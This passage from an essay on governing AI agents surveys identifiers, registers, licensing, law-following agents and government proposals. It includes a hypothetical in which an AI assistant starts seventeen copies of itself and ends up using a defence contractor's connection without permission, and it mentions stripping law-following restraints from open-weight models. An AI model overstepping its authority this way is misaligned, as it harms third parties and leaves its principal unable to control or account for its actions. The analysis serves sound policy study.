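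In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed providing the link by giving an agent an identifier that the people and agents it deals with could check. As with aircraft identifiers, it could lead to information about that agent, such as past incidents, and about others of the same type. Blycha and colleagues point out that existing protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly gave it authority.

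A register would record the missing information. In the design Blycha and colleagues advocate, an entry links each agent to an identified person or firm, and software checks the agent's proposed acts against machine-readable legal terms before the acts take effect. The responsible party can also revoke the agent's authority. Licensing would add conditions, such as proof of insurance, and the threat of losing the licence.

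Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, object that such schemes try to solve the problem of automated decisions by automating more of them, and that each new layer leaves less room for human judgement. They propose that humans define and record agents' objectives and keep control of audits, and that local bodies experiment with different rules. Their objection is strongest against software that decides whether an act is lawful, and doesn't apply to a register that only stores the owner's name, since that replaces no human judgement.

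### Agents that obey the law, and agents that read sanctions

All of these measures work through the principal, but Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that agents themselves should refuse to break the law, even when breaking it would serve their principals. As The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises their argument, the law could impose duties on agents without giving them legal personhood. Developers would not have to turn every statute into code, because AI systems can already reason about laws written in ordinary language. Future agents could work out which laws apply, keep track of changes and ask for help in difficult cases. The proposal would also address cases where liability fails to deter principals because they don't expect to be caught or have nothing to lose.

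In a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Gillian Hadfield argues that getting AI agents to follow the law is worth pursuing but insufficient. She says written rules capture only part of what a society expects, and the rest depends on how people behave and what they believe others will do. Even formal law has no effect if police won't arrest, judges won't rule and officials ignore court orders. She therefore wants agents to have normative competence, which she defines as the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to the behaviours that prompted them and adjust later actions. She also wants agents to have incentives to help enforce the rules. Because people and agents will disagree about new kinds of conduct, she calls for classification institutions that agents can understand and that work at their speed and scale.

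The proposals could lead to different conduct when a law isn't enforced. O'Keefe's agent should obey it anyway. An agent that learned only from sanctions would conclude that breaking the law was acceptable, much as drivers ignore a speed limit that police don't enforce. Such an agent could also learn a bad norm, as Vinitsky and colleagues' berry planters sometimes did. Hadfield's agents could consult an official source as well as observe sanctions, so the quality of that source matters a great deal.

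But many rules of fair dealing are not laws. Ana's agent could reserve cups at ten shops and cancel nine of the reservations at the last minute without doing anything illegal. An agent that only follows the law might see no reason to stop, but one that noticed shops refusing its next reservations would have a reason to.

### Testing the proposals on hard cases

Arbel and colleagues imagine a man in 2030 who lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which work with other companies' agents. Three months later, federal agents tell him that his network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the change.

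Identifiers might show which firm ran the unclaimed agent, provided the records outlast the agents. They would not show whose mistake it was, since each agent may have handled its own step sensibly. Courts sometimes make every responsible party liable for the whole loss and leave them to divide it among themselves. That protects the contractor, but a firm could end up paying for errors by agents it had never heard of. Law-following agents would help only if one of them could detect that the steps together amounted to a crime.

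**Laws differ between countries.** A firm that California bars from blaming its AI system might be free to try that defense elsewhere. A law-following agent needs to know whose law to follow, and two countries may impose conflicting duties on it. Hadfield's paper notes that people already belong to many groups with their own rules, and that higher institutions decide which group governs what. For example, under the US constitution, a religious community may shun members who dress immodestly but may not abuse children. Agents that trade across borders have no common authority to decide which rules apply.

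Registers work somewhat better across borders. A marketplace in Sydney cannot make a foreign operator pay damages, but it can turn away agents that lack an acceptable registration. Blycha and colleagues urge organisations to admit only registered agents. A recognised body would then decide whom to exclude, and businesses would enforce its decisions, as in Hadfield and Weingast's model. This would also shut out honest operators from countries without a recognised register.

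Slowness is a problem for any approach that depends on courts. Amazon's dispute took ten months to go from the first complaint to the appeals court's second refusal, and those rulings concerned only a temporary order. A shopping agent can make thousands of purchases in that time. Checks that run before each act are fast enough and work well for a rule such as "spend no more than $200". A court designed to decide harder questions at machine speed would need evidence, a way to correct errors and some human control over its standards, all of which take time.

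The Amazon case also shows how vague law would affect a law-following agent. In April 2026, a cautious agent might have avoided Amazon because of the trial court's order. In September, it could have concluded that shopping there for its user probably wasn't hacking, though it might still break the terms of service. Reading the statute more carefully would not have solved the problem, because two courts had read it differently. An agent could always adopt its principal's preferred reading, but that would provide little protection. It would be of little use if it refused whenever the law was unclear. Asking a human about large decisions is the obvious compromise, but it gives up much of the speed that people use agents for.

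Finally, the principal may have too little money to cover the damage. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of causing $1 million of damage, and a $5,000 safeguard would remove the risk. The safeguard is worth buying for society because it prevents an expected loss of $100,000. But a principal with only $20,000 can lose no more than that, so its expected liability is $2,000 and it saves money by skipping the safeguard. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Compulsory insurance can correct it, because an insurer that covers the whole loss would charge around $100,000 without the safeguard and very little with it. Making the developer liable as well gives victims another source of compensation.

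Identifying a principal who has no money does not compensate the victim, though it can keep the principal out of later deals. Law-following agents help most here, since they are supposed to refuse to break the law regardless of whether their principals could pay damages. But a principal can look for a model without that restraint, or remove it from one whose weights are public. Markets would therefore need some way to check which agents have the restraint, which is again a reason for registration or licensing.

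### What governments have proposed

Governments have so far offered mostly guidance on agents that deal with one another across organisations. The most detailed example is the *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* report, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It divides deployments by how much governance the agents have in common:

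- **Singular governance.** One organisation governs every agent and can change the whole system.
- **Federated governance.** Several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, so none can act alone on the whole system.
- **Open environments.** Agents meet through public infrastructure that no central authority governs.

Ana's purchase would be federated if both agents belonged to a marketplace with common rules, and open if her agent had found the shop on the web. A marketplace could require confirmation of unusual orders and cancel obvious mistakes. On the open web, Ana and the shop would have to rely on the law or on protections they had set up themselves. The report identifies who could act on each risk and where nobody could, but makes no policy recommendations. It also leaves out dealings between two consumers' agents and cases where a human principal breaks rules they had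 agreed to follow.

More specific suggestions come from outside government. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo based on a 2026 workshop with the US think tank the Brookings Institution, calls for standard agent identifiers and model registries. It also recommends testing how agents behave with other systems, monitoring and containing agents automatically, and reporting incidents before they spread. To give companies a reason to do these things, it suggests liability rules, insurance and procurement standards. Procurement standards may be the quickest of the three, because a government can refuse to buy unidentified agents without passing a law that binds everyone.
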